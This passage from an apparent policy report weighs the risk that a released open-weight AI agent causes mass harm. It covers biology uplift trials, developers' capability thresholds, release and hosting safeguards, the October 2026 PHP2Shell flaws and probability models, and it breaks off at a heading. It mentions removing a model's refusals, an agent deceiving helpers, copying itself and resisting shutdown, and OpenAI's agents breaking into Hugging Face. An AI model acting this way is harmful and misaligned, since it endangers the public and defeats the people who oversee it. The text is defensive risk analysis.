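AI helps much more with tasks that involve no physical work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biological problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for some of them. People with access to several AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. That comparison slightly favors the novices, because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

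The more important finding for a released agent is that the models often scored higher alone than with a novice. Novices apparently held the models back by asking the wrong question or overruling a correct answer. An agent would lose nothing by working on this kind of problem without a human partner, and might do better.

*ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that leading models now match or exceed human experts on tasks that combine biology with programming. In the benchmark's earlier round, biologists with doctorates and coding experience averaged 24 per cent and the best model 53 per cent. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, RAND, 2026) found that seven agents could start using specialised biological software, which normally takes training. In RAND's *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026), eight agents worked on tasks linking computer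 design to laboratory equipment. Their performance varied, but every agent produced plausible designs in at least some attempts.

"Some attempts" could mean very different things. An expert could pick the one good design out of ten, while a novice might pick a bad one and lose weeks. RAND researchers argue in *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents* that the meaning of such results depends heavily on how evaluators define, run and score the task, and that evaluators often leave these choices undocumented.

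### Why the results seem to conflict

A 2024 RAND study found that AI did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack, but another RAND paper, by Brent and McKelvey, says that AI increases it. The 2024 study asked 15 teams to plan an attack, some with a language model and the internet and the others with the internet alone. Judges found no significant difference between the two groups' plans. Brent and McKelvey asked whether a model's guidance was good enough to be dangerous, without comparing it to a group that had only the internet. Both results could be right if the internet already provided dangerous guidance.

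| Study | Who or what was tested | Task | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Written attack plans | Internet only | No significant difference |
| Brent and McKelvey | Three 2024 models | Guidance in dialogue | Nothing | Judged accurate |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory work | Internet only | No significant difference |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Computer tasks | Internet only | 4.16 times as accurate |
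| *ABC-Bench* | AI agents | Computer tasks | Human experts | Equal or better |

One of the two studies of novices found a large effect and the other found almost none. Both used models of about the same age and the same kind of comparison group, so differences between the models can't explain the gap. The obvious difference is the task. Gaps between other results probably come from the models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 Anthropic trial that found no significant benefit from Claude 3, and a later trial in which Claude Opus 4 multiplied people's scores by 2.53 and the smaller Sonnet 4 by 1.70. The trials also differed in design, so the newer models may not account for all of the improvement.

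How dangerous a model looks in a trial depends partly on what it is compared with. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a small trial in which novices used either a new model, Beam, or the open-weight model Kimi K3 to plan how to reconstruct a virus that could be used as a weapon. The Beam group scored lower, though the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that releasing Beam added little risk beyond that of Kimi K3. The trial doesn't show whether either model was safe, because no group worked without AI.

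The amount of help a model gives also depends on the attacker, and would differ greatly between a lone undergraduate and a failed doctoral student with a private income. James Zhang complains in his thesis that developers rarely specify whom their tests are meant to represent. He proposes describing attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Most trials have used novices because they are easier to recruit. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* calls for researchers to start designing trials with experts, and says that nobody yet knows whether laboratory trials overstate or understate the effect of AI in the real world.

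Forecasters expect even a large measured benefit to produce a smaller increase in risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they said that if a repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold benefit, they would expect the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people to double. They evidently believed that lack of motive, lack of materials and other obstacles would still stop most attempts.

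### What developers say about their own models

AI companies have become less confident that their models won't help people make biological or chemical weapons. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its next generation of models could meaningfully help people with no scientific background to develop a biological weapon. In February 2026, Anthropic said that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. It added that ruling out the next level of capability "may soon be difficult or impossible" with the tests then in use.

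A model reaches the lower of Anthropic's two capability levels, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the higher level, CB-2, if it could do the work of the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In June, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called the second judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic put Claude Opus 5 at the same level in July, and later put Mythos 5.1 there "with some uncertainty".

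A company that treats a model as having reached CB-1 applies stronger safeguards in case it has, without waiting for proof. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use Mythos 5 to make such weapons. This caution is sensible, but it means the label alone is not a measure of how many beginners would succeed.

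The tests for the higher threshold may also be falling behind the models. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the Mythos 5.1 assessment, said the newest automated CB-2 test it knew of dated from May 2026. It urged Anthropic to develop new ones with outside organisations and to run more trials with people.

Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic withholds protein design and some other biological research abilities from general users of its most capable model. Companies have commercial reasons to describe their products as powerful, but this restriction makes the model less useful to those users. An open-weight model with the same abilities would have no such restriction once someone had removed its safeguards. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss found little added biological risk, but gpt-oss is a much weaker model from 2025.

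Most people who could use an AI's most advanced help are scientists. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which it had blocked people from using Claude for worrying biological research. Gounder (2026) notes in *Anthropic report* that all five involved scientists. These cases don't prove that anyone meant harm, but they are a reason to consider what scientists could do with an AI's help, as well as what beginners could do.

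There is much less evidence about chemical weapons. Meta's safety framework covers both biological and chemical weapons, for instance, but the tests in its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) concentrate on biology. This leaves a gap in the evidence about the lower threshold, which an attacker could reach without anything contagious. The biological trials can't substitute for chemical ones, because someone who is bad at growing cells may be good at chemistry.

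### From an adviser to an agent in charge

An attacker advised by AI still provides the labor, premises and money, and decides what to do next. Handing only those decisions to an agent might help the attacker. In the computer-based trial, the models did better without a novice in charge, and in the laboratory trial, novices often acted on a bad plan. An agent that ran the project, asked its own questions and gave a willing person one instruction at a time might avoid some of those mistakes. None of these trials tested that arrangement, so an agent may help an attacker more than a chatbot did in the trials.

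Such an attacker would have released an agent in only a limited sense, because the project would stop if the attacker stopped. An agent without a willing partner would have to find people to do the physical work and persuade or deceive them. It would also have to obtain supplies and premises, which the laboratory trial provided, and rely on other people's descriptions of what had happened in the lab. If the work failed, the agent might not know whether its design was wrong, its helper had made a mistake, or its helper was lying.

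An agent's high scores on computer tasks are almost no evidence that it could help with a biological or chemical attack. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, expects agents to coordinate several biological software tools across the research process, from planning to automated laboratory work. That would reduce the need for expert helpers, but the agent would still depend on companies that own laboratories and sell materials. Unknown customers with no institutional affiliation are the ones these companies have most reason to question.

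Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, offer a simple way to think about the overall effect on terrorism:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

They think agents and AI-assisted planning will probably increase the number of attempts, by helping more people try, and the share that succeed, by improving their plans. They are less sure about severity, because an attacker still has to carry out the attack physically. If AI doubled both the number of attempts and the success rate, expected harm would quadruple even if each successful attack was no worse than before.

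The formula gives a less alarming result for a released agent at present. More people might start one, since it takes so little effort, but each attempt would be much less likely to succeed without a capable human partner. The risk of a global biological catastrophe therefore still comes mainly from people who are willing to do the work themselves, especially those who already have some training.

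## What could prevent or stop it

A released agent causes a catastrophe only if all six conditions hold, so in principle defenders need to prevent just one of them. But many existing defences depend on a company controlling access to the model, and someone who downloads an open-weight model can use it without going through a company. Defenders can still influence which models are released, what an agent can rent or buy, and how well the systems it attacks withstand it.

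### The decision to release a model

A developer can refuse to publish a model's weights, but it can't take them back afterward. Developers have had no common standard for deciding when to publish. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues observed that one company could publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They noted that Meta had released the weights of its most advanced models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework.

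The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 is an attempt at such a standard. They work at Z.ai and at Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety. They ask a developer to consider four things: the settings in which people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after someone has modified it, and how much harm society could absorb. They consider a release too risky when the first three together create more risk than society could absorb. The framework has no formula for this comparison, so the developer has to use judgement.

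The developer then puts the model in one of three zones. A model in the green zone is safe enough to publish even if somebody removes its safeguards. In the yellow zone, the developer holds back the weights at first and either gives access only to vetted researchers or approved users, or runs the model on its own computers. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. Tse and colleagues want these limits to be stricter for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer can't monitor how open-weight models are used.

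Z.ai gives its own GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Selected security companies tested the model first, then customers could use it online, and Z.ai released the weights last. This gave defenders a valuable head start, but it did not keep the model from attackers for long.

The framework also bases the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them would need the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them would need only a light check. This works for assessing marginal risk but not absolute risk, since a model that lags behind the leaders of December 2026 may still have the capabilities that caused alarm in April. The framework also sets fixed "red lines" for cyberattacks and biological threats, which should catch such a model if developers apply them honestly.

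It is too early to say whether the framework has changed any decision. The unilateralist's curse also applies, since OpenAI's careful testing of gpt-oss did not restrain Moonshot or DeepSeek.

### Safeguards and identity checks at providers

Companies that run closed models filter requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Some also check who their customers are. Since 2025, OpenAI has required organisations to verify their identity with a government document before using some of its advanced models through its programming interface.

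The providers' protections seem to work against open misuse, since they produced nearly all the refusals that Saebo and colleagues recorded in closed models. Account closures work more slowly, since Anthropic shut out the criminal who had used Claude Code for extortion, but only after the thefts. People could avoid identity checks by buying access from the illegal resellers that Britain's NCSC has described, because a reseller's customers never deal directly with the provider.

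None of this applies to a model on the user's own machine. A developer can publish the weights with a separate program that screens requests, but anyone who runs the model can switch that program off. Tse and colleagues think such add-ons are still worth having because they prevent accidents and deter unsophisticated users. The add-ons are unlikely to deter someone who has already looked for an uncensored model.

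Researchers have proposed ways to give developers some control over a model after its release. One is to encrypt the weights so that the model runs only after authorised decryption, but nobody has demonstrated this on the largest models. Another is to put a hidden mark in the weights so that investigators can tell which model a modified copy came from. An attacker can remove the mark with some effort, and it is more useful for explaining an attack afterwards than for preventing one.

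The closest substitute for a provider is the website that distributes the weights or the company that hosts the model for paying users. Tse and colleagues describe identity checks and monitoring by these businesses as among the main remaining means of control. A host can monitor what an agent is doing and cut it off, but a distribution site can only remove a file, which doesn't affect the copies people already have. Restrictions on a model's use also tend to disappear when somebody uploads a modified version under a new name.

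### Cloud companies, payment firms and DNA suppliers

Most people who want to run the largest open-weight models must rent the hardware, so cloud companies are a natural place to check for misuse. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained very large models. Neither requirement fits a released agent well, because the proposal did not cover American customers and the reports applied to training, which takes far more computing than running an existing model. A rented machine running a destructive agent also looks much like one running a customer-service bot unless the cloud company inspects its customers' work, which most customers would not accept.

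Laws against money laundering already require banks and payment firms to identify their customers. These checks are designed to catch people who move criminal money, and a payment of $46 a day for computing would not look suspicious. *RepliBench* is still the best public evidence that identity checks would hinder an agent, but it applies only when no owner opens the accounts for the agent.

DNA suppliers are a better checkpoint because they control something physical. Many of them compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and ask questions about customers they don't know. These checks apply whether a person, a closed model or an open-weight model designed the sequence. In 2025, Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software missed them. The team warned suppliers and worked with them on a fix before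 publishing, and the updated software caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work.

Screening is far from universal, though. A 2024 US framework applied only to buyers with federal research funding, and President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025. Tse and colleagues list mandatory checks by suppliers among measures to make society more resilient. Such a rule would be one of the few that protect against both open-weight and closed models, but it would not help against chemical weapons.

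### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The owners of a network can repair its weaknesses without knowing who will attack it or with which model. How well this works depends largely on how quickly they do it. The clearest recent test came in October 2026, with two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by some 70 per cent of websites. Under the right conditions, the flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run commands on someone else's server.

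A developer had come across the underlying problem two years earlier, in 2024, while fixing something else, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Nobody knew a practical way to exploit it, and every possible repair risked breaking other software. The security team needed consensus to act and couldn't reach it, so work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation, a non-profit that funds work on PHP, calls this "a structural failure".

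AI-assisted research ended the delay. The security company Calif began an audit on 30 July 2026 under an OpenAI programme and reported a working attack on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. The PHP Foundation then made the repair its top priority and people worked through weekends, but the patches still took 71 days to come out. Large web hosts received the patches privately beforehand so they could protect many sites at once.

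The two flaws almost stayed secret until the planned release, but their identifiers began to circulate online on 20 October, two days before it. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working, and that copies spread after the company deleted it. Early on 21 October, the company Chainguard published software containing the repair, which any attacker could then study. The PHP Foundation brought its release forward by a day. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline while they installed it.

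Some attackers tried to exploit the flaws before the leak. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI says that AI found the flaws before attackers did. That may well be true, since OpenAI's report came two months before the first known attempt, but the flaws were still unpatched when the attempts began.

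SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by the morning of 26 October, after the patches were released, a laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attempts to exploit the flaws, from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. Nobody had reported a mass break-in. One researcher recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoy servers he had set up to be easy to attack. A security company withdrew its claim that the flaws had led to a breach at a European government agency.

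A few targeted attacks did succeed. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Dream attributed to a Chinese attacker. The attacker started from a list of about 19,000 firewalls, narrowed it to 240 and broke into 24, two of which appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Dream found traces of Claude Code and of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi, though the traces don't show how much of the work these tools did. At the end of October, *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reported that attackers had taken over Palo Alto Networks firewalls but no sites running WordPress, the popular publishing software.

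By December it was reasonable to ask, as Irei (2026) did in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, whether this had been an emergency or "mass hysteria". The early warnings overstated what attackers could do in the first week. But a quiet week after a large defensive effort is poor evidence that the effort was unnecessary. Whittaker attributes the quiet week to the private distribution of patches and to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. The security company Trail of Bits built an attack that its chief executive called "production-grade" and said worked against standard configurations, but the company kept it private. If an attacker had built the same thing a week earlier, October might have been much worse.

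### Whether attack or defence has the advantage

In the PHP case, the defenders had the strongest models and a private warning, and they can't count on having both every time. Someone limited to open-weight models would have had to wait until those models could find the flaws. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months in computer security, the 71 days of repair work left roughly two to five months for people to install the patches, which is plenty for a well-run website.

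Many systems are not well run. Greig cites an analysis which found that at least 758,000 of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, or about 15 per cent, used versions too old to receive the patches. Cisco's security researchers estimated that around half of all vulnerable systems might never get them. The lag offers those systems no lasting protection. It also shrinks once a patch is public, because an attacker can study the patch and no longer needs a model good enough to discover the flaw.

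Repairing flaws also takes people, and so far AI has increased their workload more than it has increased the number of people doing the work. Between 1 July and mid-October, the PHP security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI helps the team sort reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch. In November, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported seven more critical flaws, one of them left by an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell.

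Over a longer period, AI could help defenders more than attackers. A developer can use AI to search a program for flaws before releasing it, and a single repair protects every copy that receives it. If good software contains a limited number of serious flaws, each one that defenders find and fix leaves fewer for attackers. This argument is plausible for software that somebody maintains and pays for. It applies much less to hospital equipment or factory controllers that nobody has updated in ten years, and an agent whose only goal is damage can target those systems.

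Detecting an intruder matters as much as keeping it out, and current agents are easier to detect because their activity is conspicuous. Monitoring works equally well against open-weight and closed models because it relies on the intruder's behavior. But it requires someone to respond to alarms at any hour.

Biological attacks are harder to defend against than cyberattacks because countermeasures take longer to deploy. A software patch can reach a million machines in a day. The first COVID-19 vaccines were developed at record speed but still took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, and then people had to make, deliver and accept billions of doses. A pathogen released by an attacker could spread throughout that time. Better disease surveillance, ventilation and protective equipment would help whatever the cause of an outbreak, but they take years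 to put in place, so a society has to pay for them before it knows whether it will need them.

### Shutting down a running agent

If an agent runs on a company's service or on rented hardware, the company can stop it within minutes of deciding to, but making that decision takes longer. In July 2026, OpenAI needed about eight days to discover that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, even though it owned the machines and had complete records. An outsider would first have to trace the attack through the computers the agent had used, then persuade a hosting company, perhaps in another country, that one of its customers was responsible.

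The nearest precedent is the fight against networks of hijacked computers. In January 2021, police in several countries took over the servers behind Emotet, a network that criminals used to spread other malicious software. The operation worked, but Emotet had human operators who could rebuild it, and it was back by November. An agent whose owner is dead or in prison would have to rebuild itself, and METR thought the agents of early 2026 would do that badly.

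If the agent runs on a privately owned machine, police have to find the building and enter it to shut the machine down. Doing so would probably stop the agent, unless it has copied itself elsewhere. There is no public case of anyone hunting down a released agent that was trying to survive, so the evidence on this step comes from METR's exercises and analogies such as the Emotet botnet.

Defenders who can't find the agent can disconnect what it is attacking, as the operators of hundreds of websites did in October. This buys time and needs no one else's cooperation, but it stops the service just as a successful attack would. A ministry can do without its website for a day, but a hospital or an electricity grid can't go offline as easily because lives depend on it.

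### The dispute over open weights

Hardly anyone in this dispute wants to ban open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues, who favour more caution, recommend that developers open a model in stages, as evidence grows that they can manage its risks, and withhold it when there is a credible threat of misuse. They accept that nobody has yet seen catastrophic misuse of an open-weight model, but argue that this isn't evidence of safety while models' abilities are growing so fast. If developers wait for clear evidence of harm, the model that caused it will already be on thousands of computers.

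Releasing models openly already has visible benefits, and Tse and colleagues list many of them, although their framework would restrict some releases. Outsiders can check a developer's claims and do some research on how models work inside that would be impossible without the weights. Defenders can adapt a model and run it on their own machines, without sending sensitive data to another company or depending on its permission. Poorer countries and speakers of neglected languages get models that no company would have built for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that such benefits may outweigh the added risk.

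Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more general case against restriction in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that a model usually can't identify harmful requests, because the harm depends on what the user does next. The same persuasive email could be used for marketing or fraud. They therefore argue that the main defences belong downstream of the model, in email filters, patched software and controls on dangerous materials. They also expect restriction to fail as the knowledge and computing needed to build models spread. In the meantime, they argue, it makes the world more fragile, because everyone comes to depend on a few companies whose failures affect all their customers at once. They would prefer governments to invest in resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

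The October episode partly supports them. Patching protected most websites, and it would have worked whether or not the attacker used an AI model. But the people who found the flaws had privileged access to leading AI companies' tools before most attackers had anything as good. That head start exists only because some models are not available to everyone. The episode also shows how limited resilience can be. Only a handful of people understood the relevant code in a language that most of the web relies on, and Whittaker notes that large technology companies pay little towards the language's upkeep.

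Restricting access to AI has its own dangers. Hendrycks and his co-authors, who take the released-agent scenario seriously, warn that governments might respond to it with intense surveillance and try to keep AI in the hands of a trusted minority. They think this could easily go too far and lead to an entrenched totalitarian regime that uses AI to stay in power. A policy that stops a lone killer by giving a few people unchecked power would replace one catastrophic risk with another. This is a reason to prefer restrictions on particular abilities in particular models over a general rule that only approved companies may have advanced AI.

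The two sides disagree more in principle than they need to about any particular model. When people can repair the damage and learn from it, as they can after most break-ins, resilience is a good answer, and the benefits of openness may justify a few extra attacks. With a contagious disease, the first successful attack could be the catastrophe, leaving no chance to improve the defences. The case for withholding a model, or removing part of its knowledge before release, is therefore much stronger for biology than for general programming ability, which defenders need as much as attackers do and which several developers would publish anyway.

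### What the law requires, and of whom

The European Union's AI Act has the most demanding rules on open-weight models. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, test them against attack, report serious incidents and protect them from theft, even if they publish the weights. A voluntary code of practice, completed in July 2025, explains how to comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code concentrates on safeguards and documentation before release because models are hard to monitor afterward.

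Under the EU rules, someone who modifies a model can also become responsible for it if the change significantly alters its abilities or its risk. However, the European Commission's guidelines suggest counting a modification only when it takes more than about a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the rules probably wouldn't make a person who did this responsible for the model.

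California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It doesn't require developers to get permission before releasing a model, open or closed. It also has limited practical reach over open-weight models, because the leading ones come from Chinese companies.

The federal government has gone further with closed models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give it access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. A Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), treats the result as licensing in practice.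 The Anthropic case shows that a government can get a closed model withdrawn at short notice, but with an open-weight model, such an order would have to come before publication.

Chinese policy matters more than Californian or EU law for what a small actor can download. China's 2023 rules for generative AI services apply to both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues found that the rules dealt mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has since asked developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about a model's risks and specify prohibited uses. These are only recommendations, and an attacker can ignore a list of prohibited uses as easily as a licence. A binding Chinese requirement to test models before publishing their weights would probably do more to limit what attackers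 can get than any Californian or EU law.

All these rules are aimed at developers and companies. None of them would stop an anonymous individual from running a model they had already downloaded, and the AI Act exempts people from its duties on users when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unsettled who is responsible when somebody modifies an open-weight model and causes harm with it. Criminal law still applies, since hacking and murder are crimes whatever tool the criminal uses, but the police have to find the person first, and the threat of prison does little to deter someone who expects to die. Before an attack, the law can reach a would-be attacker mainly through the businesses they need: the host that runs the model, the company that rents out the machine or the laboratory supplier that takes the order.

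## How likely the scenario is

No released agent has caused a catastrophe, so nobody can use past cases to calculate the chance that one will. A simple formula still shows how the six conditions combine and which unknown matters most.

### From six conditions to one probability

Let n be the number of serious attempts each year. An attempt requires somebody who wants mass harm and has a capable model with weak safeguards, so n already accounts for the first two conditions. Let s be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. It is the product of four chances: that the agent pursues the goal, that it then stays running long enough, that it has a route to large-scale harm, and that defences fail.

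Over T years there are nT attempts. If they are independent of one another, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − s)^(nT), which is very close to exp(−nsT) when s is small. Therefore:

P(at least one success) ≈ 1 − exp(−nsT)

The numbers below are invented to show how the formula behaves over ten years. They are not estimates.

| Illustration | Attempts per year (n) | Success per attempt (s) | Chance within ten years |
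|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 per cent |
| Middle | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5 per cent |
| High | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.9 per cent |

The inputs in neighbouring rows differ only by factors of ten, but the resulting likelihood ranges from negligible to nearly certain. None of the rows is easy to refute with public evidence.

Because n and s enter the formula only as a product, a tenfold change in either has the same effect. In practice, s adds more uncertainty to the answer because less is known about it. It is a product of four fractions, so if each guess could be wrong by a factor of ten, s could be wrong by a factor of 10,000. There are no records for estimating s, but police records and past attacks give at least some idea of how many people want mass death, even though such people are rare and nobody has counted them.

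The value of s also depends on how much harm counts as success. If the middle row describes the lower threshold and only one success in 1,000 goes on to kill millions, the ten-year chance of a global catastrophe would be about 0.01 per cent.

The chance that a single attempt succeeds, s, will not stay the same for ten years. With 100 attempts a year and a constant s of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one success in ten years is 1 per cent. If s starts at that level and doubles every year, the chance is 64 per cent, and half of the expected successes fall in the final year. METR's time horizons double much faster than once a year, but s also depends on defences, which lower it as they improve, and nobody has worked out how much a longer time horizon raises it. A long-range forecast is therefore mostly a guess about whether defences will keep up.

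### Two opposite errors

The scenario's probability can be estimated by multiplying the probabilities of the conditions it requires, but only if each figure is the chance of that condition given that all the earlier ones hold. It is easy to use the chance of each condition on its own by mistake. Someone could then dismiss the scenario by listing many conditions, since even six at 10 per cent each come to one in a million.

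Multiplying the average chances of the four conditions in s can give a result that is far too low. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the attacker's agent is excellent and each condition holds 90 per cent of the time. Otherwise, each holds 5 per cent of the time. Each condition then holds 13.5 per cent of the time on average, and multiplying the four averages gives about 1 in 3,000. The correct answer is 6.6 per cent, about 200 times higher, because nearly all the successes come from excellent agents.

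Nuclear engineers have dealt with this problem for decades. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice of breaking a disaster into smaller failures back to an American reactor safety study of 1975. The method works well when the failures can be listed in advance and are independent of each other. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami knocked out nearly all of the plant's emergency generators, so having many of them helped much less than a calculation based on independent failures would have suggested.

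Jackson and colleagues doubt that the reactor methods will work for AI without substantial adaptation, because a general-purpose system can fail in ways that nobody listed in advance. One alternative they describe is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events leading up to it. This accounts properly for dependence between events, but someone has to supply every conditional probability, and experts find these hard to estimate well.

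Dependence between the conditions can also lower the overall probability. People who choose an agent because it takes little effort are probably worse than average at keeping one running, so meeting the first condition makes the fourth less likely.

Even a large number of attempts may not make a success likely, because they could all fail for the same reason. Suppose there are 1,000 attempts, with an average chance of success of 1 in 1,000. If the attempts are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. But the average might instead reflect uncertainty about what this generation of agents can do at all. If there is a 99 per cent chance that no agent can manage it, and a 1 per cent chance that each attempt succeeds one time in ten, the average is still 1 in 1,000, but the chance of any success is only 1 per cent.

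Real attempts would probably fall between these extremes. Most attackers would use the same few open-weight models and similar scaffolds against similar defences, so their failures would be correlated. Failed attempts would also alert defenders. But attackers can learn from one another, and a scaffold that works can spread quickly, as ARTEX did. Shared causes tend to raise the estimate for a single attempt above the naive product, and to lower the estimate for many attempts below what the formula gives.

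### What experts and forecasters have estimated

Some fairly high estimates come from a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 how likely each of 24 kinds of AI risk was to cause catastrophic harm within five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

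The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of doing this if governments and organisations took no additional precautions. For "dangerous capabilities" the average was 21.5 per cent, with a confidence interval of 16.9 to 26.4. With practical precautions in place, five risks stayed above 10 per cent, including dangerous capabilities and "weapons and cyberattacks". InternetUA's *Axios назвало найбільший страх розробників ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an Axios report, puts both at 12 per cent.

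A released agent fits in both categories but would account for only part of either figure. The weapons and cyberattacks category covers people who deliberately use AI as a tool, including attackers who only take its advice. The dangerous capabilities category covers misuse, accidents, and systems that act against everyone's wishes.

The figures may also be too high. If the 24 risks were independent, the experts' answers would imply at least an 89 per cent chance of one or more catastrophes by late 2030 (1 − 0.9^18 × 0.95^6). The panel did not predict this, since the categories overlap heavily, but the calculation suggests that people who rate dangers one at a time can end up with a total they might not accept. The financial threshold is also much easier to reach than a million deaths, since $100 billion is about ten times the damage from NotPetya. Saeri and colleagues say that the averages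 "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites far lower estimates from a different group of experts, who put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe of any kind at 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050. The 2030 estimate is about one-seventieth of the Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities alone. Some of the gap is probably because the two groups answered different questions, but it is so large that expert opinion does little to narrow the range of estimates.

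By the same formula, if released agents accounted for the whole 0.3 per cent and there were 100 attempts a year for four years, each attempt would have roughly a 1 in 130,000 chance of success. These lower figures also imply a nearly constant risk of a little under 0.1 per cent a year before and after 2030. That is odd if AI keeps improving at its present speed, unless the experts expected defences to improve about as fast.

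The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) now also collects forecasts from AI models. Each week, several leading models search the web and then give probabilities for AI-related, biological and cyber catastrophes, with their reasons. They also estimate how those risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. The best models are approaching the accuracy of skilled human forecasters on ordinary questions. However, forecasters can learn from their mistakes on those questions because the answers become known, and nobody gets such practice with catastrophes. The models also learn from much of the same text, including earlier human forecasts, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts.

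In an earlier forecast by the institute, *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (July 2025), the median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent. This would rise to 1.5 per cent once AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Over ten years, the chances would be about 3 and 14 per cent. The forecast covers laboratory accidents and attackers helped by AI, but not AI agents working alone. The experts answered before the laboratory trial that found no significant benefit for novices, and that result is some reason to think that a fivefold rise was too high.

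Other well-known assessments don't give a usable number. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews the evidence on misuse and loss of control separately, without an overall probability for either, and a released agent falls between the two. In October 2026 a study in *The Lancet* named malicious use of AI and nuclear war as threats that could cause human extinction this century. A typical headline was Euronews' *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026), but Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) quotes the more cautious statement that the likelihood of both "remains low". Malicious use includes use by states as well as individuals, so the study is little help in judging the risk from individuals or small groups.

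Kempkey and colleagues judge it "likely" that AI will increase the number of successful terrorist attacks. They are clear that they make no claim about the size of the increase, and that all their judgements assume violent groups will get hold of capable AI.

### Predictions about the first attack

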